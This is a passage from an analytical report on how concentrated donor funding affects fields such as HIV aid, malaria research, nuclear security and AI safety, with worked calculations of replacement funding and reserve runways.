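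The American share of HIV aid reached 81 percent in 2024, close to Gates's share of neglected-disease philanthropy. It fell to 74 percent in 2025, the year of the worst cut to HIV aid, because the United States paid $2.1 billion less. The HHI fell by about 1,000 points (our calculation: 80.7² − 74.2²), so HIV aid became less concentrated by both measures.

Other governments' combined giving stayed flat. To replace the lost money, they would have had to increase their giving from $1.6 billion to $3.7 billion, and the next-largest donor, France, gave only $280 million in total.

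The cuts also came with almost no warning. The Trump administration froze HIV projects early in 2025 and then cancelled many of them. Congress kept approving HIV money at a steady level, so clinics could not have predicted the cuts from the American budget. Some of the approved money could still be paid out, but the administration's strategy implies $7.3 billion less for countries over the next five years than over the previous five.

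Other donors can withdraw when the largest one does. Governments' payments to UNAIDS itself fell by $109 million, or 65 percent, in 2025. The end of American support accounts for only $50 million of this. Part of the rest is due to the Netherlands having paid its 2025 contribution a year early, but several governments did cut their contributions.

### Setting the agenda

A dominant donor that keeps funding a field can also harm it, by narrowing what researchers study and making fewer people feel free to disagree. The best-known complaint came from Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme. In February 2008, the *New York Times* reported on his memo to the organisation's director-general about the Gates Foundation's growing dominance in malaria research.

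Kochi argued that leading malaria scientists had become a "cartel" whose funding was linked, so each had reason to protect the others' work. WHO was finding it harder to get independent reviews. He also objected that the foundation and scientists it supported were pressing WHO to recommend giving infants a preventive dose of malaria medicine at routine vaccination visits. He thought the evidence didn't yet justify the recommendation.

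WHO recommended the treatment in 2010 for parts of Africa with enough malaria and little resistance to the drug. That makes it hard to argue that the foundation had pushed a bad idea on the world's malaria programmes. The complaint about reviewers could still be valid, because a process can reach a correct conclusion even when too few people are free to object. The memo is also one official's account of a dispute he was involved in.

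In 2023, the Gates Foundation supplied 26 percent of malaria research money, slightly less than the NIH. But a donor with a modest share of a field's funding can have the effect Kochi described on debate about a particular treatment, if it pays most of the few dozen people who understand that treatment. A donor's share of the whole field's funding is therefore a poor guide to its influence over the agenda.

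In a 2009 *Lancet* paper, David McCoy and colleagues examined 1,094 global health grants that the foundation made from 1998 to 2007, worth $8.95 billion. Twenty organisations received 65 percent of the money. International bodies such as WHO and the vaccine alliance Gavi received 40 percent, and 82 percent of the rest went to recipients in the United States. In the same issue, Robert Black and colleagues found a poor match between the foundation's funding and the diseases that kill the most children.

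Both findings are about priorities, and neither shows that research became worse. An American university may run its trials in Africa, and a donor that looks for gaps should not allocate money by how common each disease is if governments already pay for work on the most common ones. A better test would be whether scientists dropped promising work when the Gates Foundation entered their field, or whether other funders followed its choices, but neither study was designed to find that out.

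MacArthur's nuclear programme is a clearer example of the risk. Its goal for weapons material depended on cooperation between governments, and the Trump administration left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that governments and experts had been working on the problem since the 1960s, so a breakthrough within five or ten years was never likely. When the foundation missed its target, it stopped funding the whole field, including work unrelated to that target.

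### The case for a dominant funder

A large donor acting alone can pay for projects that a committee of small donors probably would not. In 1987, MacArthur funded a trip by American scientists and environmentalists on a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles, where they took joint measurements with the Soviets. John Holdren, then on MacArthur's board and later President Obama's science adviser, doubted that anyone else would have paid for it, though he is not a neutral judge of the foundation. MacArthur grantees also helped develop ideas behind the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of former Soviet nuclear weapons.

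Patience is another advantage. Tierney's organisation didn't have to reapply to MacArthur every year as long as its work was on track, which saved time and made planning easier. Toma argues that groups struggle to take risks or attract talent without large, flexible, multi-year grants. She also warns against a group's only funder giving it enough to survive but never enough to succeed.

The tuberculosis vaccine M72 is the best example of how large one project can be relative to a field's philanthropic funding. In a mid-stage trial, it roughly halved the number of infected adults who fell ill over three years. Its developer, the drug company GSK, licensed it to the Gates Medical Research Institute in 2020 because a vaccine used mostly in poor countries offers little profit. The final trial began in 2024 and needs about 20,000 participants. Gates and Wellcome pledged $550 million for it, nearly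 twice the $284 million that all philanthropists gave to tuberculosis research in 2023.

In a field with fifty equal donors, almost all of them would have had to agree on one vaccine and keep backing it for years. If the vaccine works, it could be the first new one for tuberculosis in a century. If it fails, the concentration of funding will have cost the field a great deal of money that could have tested other candidates. The trial is a strong argument for having at least one very large donor but a weaker argument for having only one, since Wellcome's contribution made the trial easier to fund and gave a second set of experts a say in it.

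### What matters besides the share

The largest donor's share still matters because it determines how much more the other donors would have to give to make up for a cut. If the largest donor provides a share *s* of total funding and cuts its giving by 30 percent, the others must increase theirs by a fraction 0.3 × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) to keep the total steady. The table gives our calculations.

| Largest donor's share | Increase needed from all other donors |
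|---|---|
| 25% (MacArthur in criminal justice) | 10% |
| 45% (MacArthur's own estimate for nuclear security) | 25% |
| 72% (Coefficient in AI safety, 2025) | 77% |
| 83% (Gates in neglected-disease philanthropy) | 146% |

If a funder that provides 25 percent of a field's money cuts back, other donors might be able to make up the difference in an ordinary year. If its share is 72 percent or more, they would have to nearly double their giving or increase it even further.

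Advance notice gives grantees time to look for money, but other donors may not exist. MacArthur gave its grantees almost three years' notice and final grants equal to two years of its usual giving, yet more than half of the anchor organisations found no replacement funding in that time. The HIV projects that lost American money in 2025 would still have been far better off with those terms. To leave AI safety on the same terms, Coefficient would have to set aside about $818 million, twice its 2025 grants (our calculation). The evaluation advises funders to plan the ending from the start and be clear with grantees about it.

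If a donor leaves without notice, an organisation can use its reserves to keep up its spending. The number of months they will last is the reserves, counted in months of the full budget, divided by the share of the budget lost. A group with six months' reserves can carry on unchanged for 24 months if it loses a donor who supplied a quarter of its budget, as MacArthur did for the Arms Control Association. If the donor supplied 80 percent, which Todd found was common among groups that Good Ventures funds, the same reserves last seven and a half months (our calculations: 6 ÷ 0.25 and 6 ÷ 0.8).

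Many organisations would have to do more than spend their savings if a dominant funder cut back. After the US federal government reduced its funding, substantial numbers of American non-profits cut staff and expenses while also borrowing and drawing on reserves, according to an Urban Institute study reported in *Federal Cutbacks Hit Nonprofits Hard* (Athitakis, 2026).

Other funders help only if they have enough money and are willing to spend it on the same work. Britain stepped in for the PDPs in 2024, at least for a year, but no government did so in HIV aid. Nuclear security had a willing replacement funder with experienced staff, but lost it because its money disappeared.

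The cryptocurrency exchange's collapse had nothing to do with MacArthur's change of strategy, but the field happened to need the donor tied to the exchange just after MacArthur had announced its exit. AI safety faces a more predictable version of this problem, because the fortunes of its largest donors and its likely new ones may all depend on AI. Even if new money brought Coefficient's share down to a third, a single fall in the stock market could leave most of the large donors with less to give.
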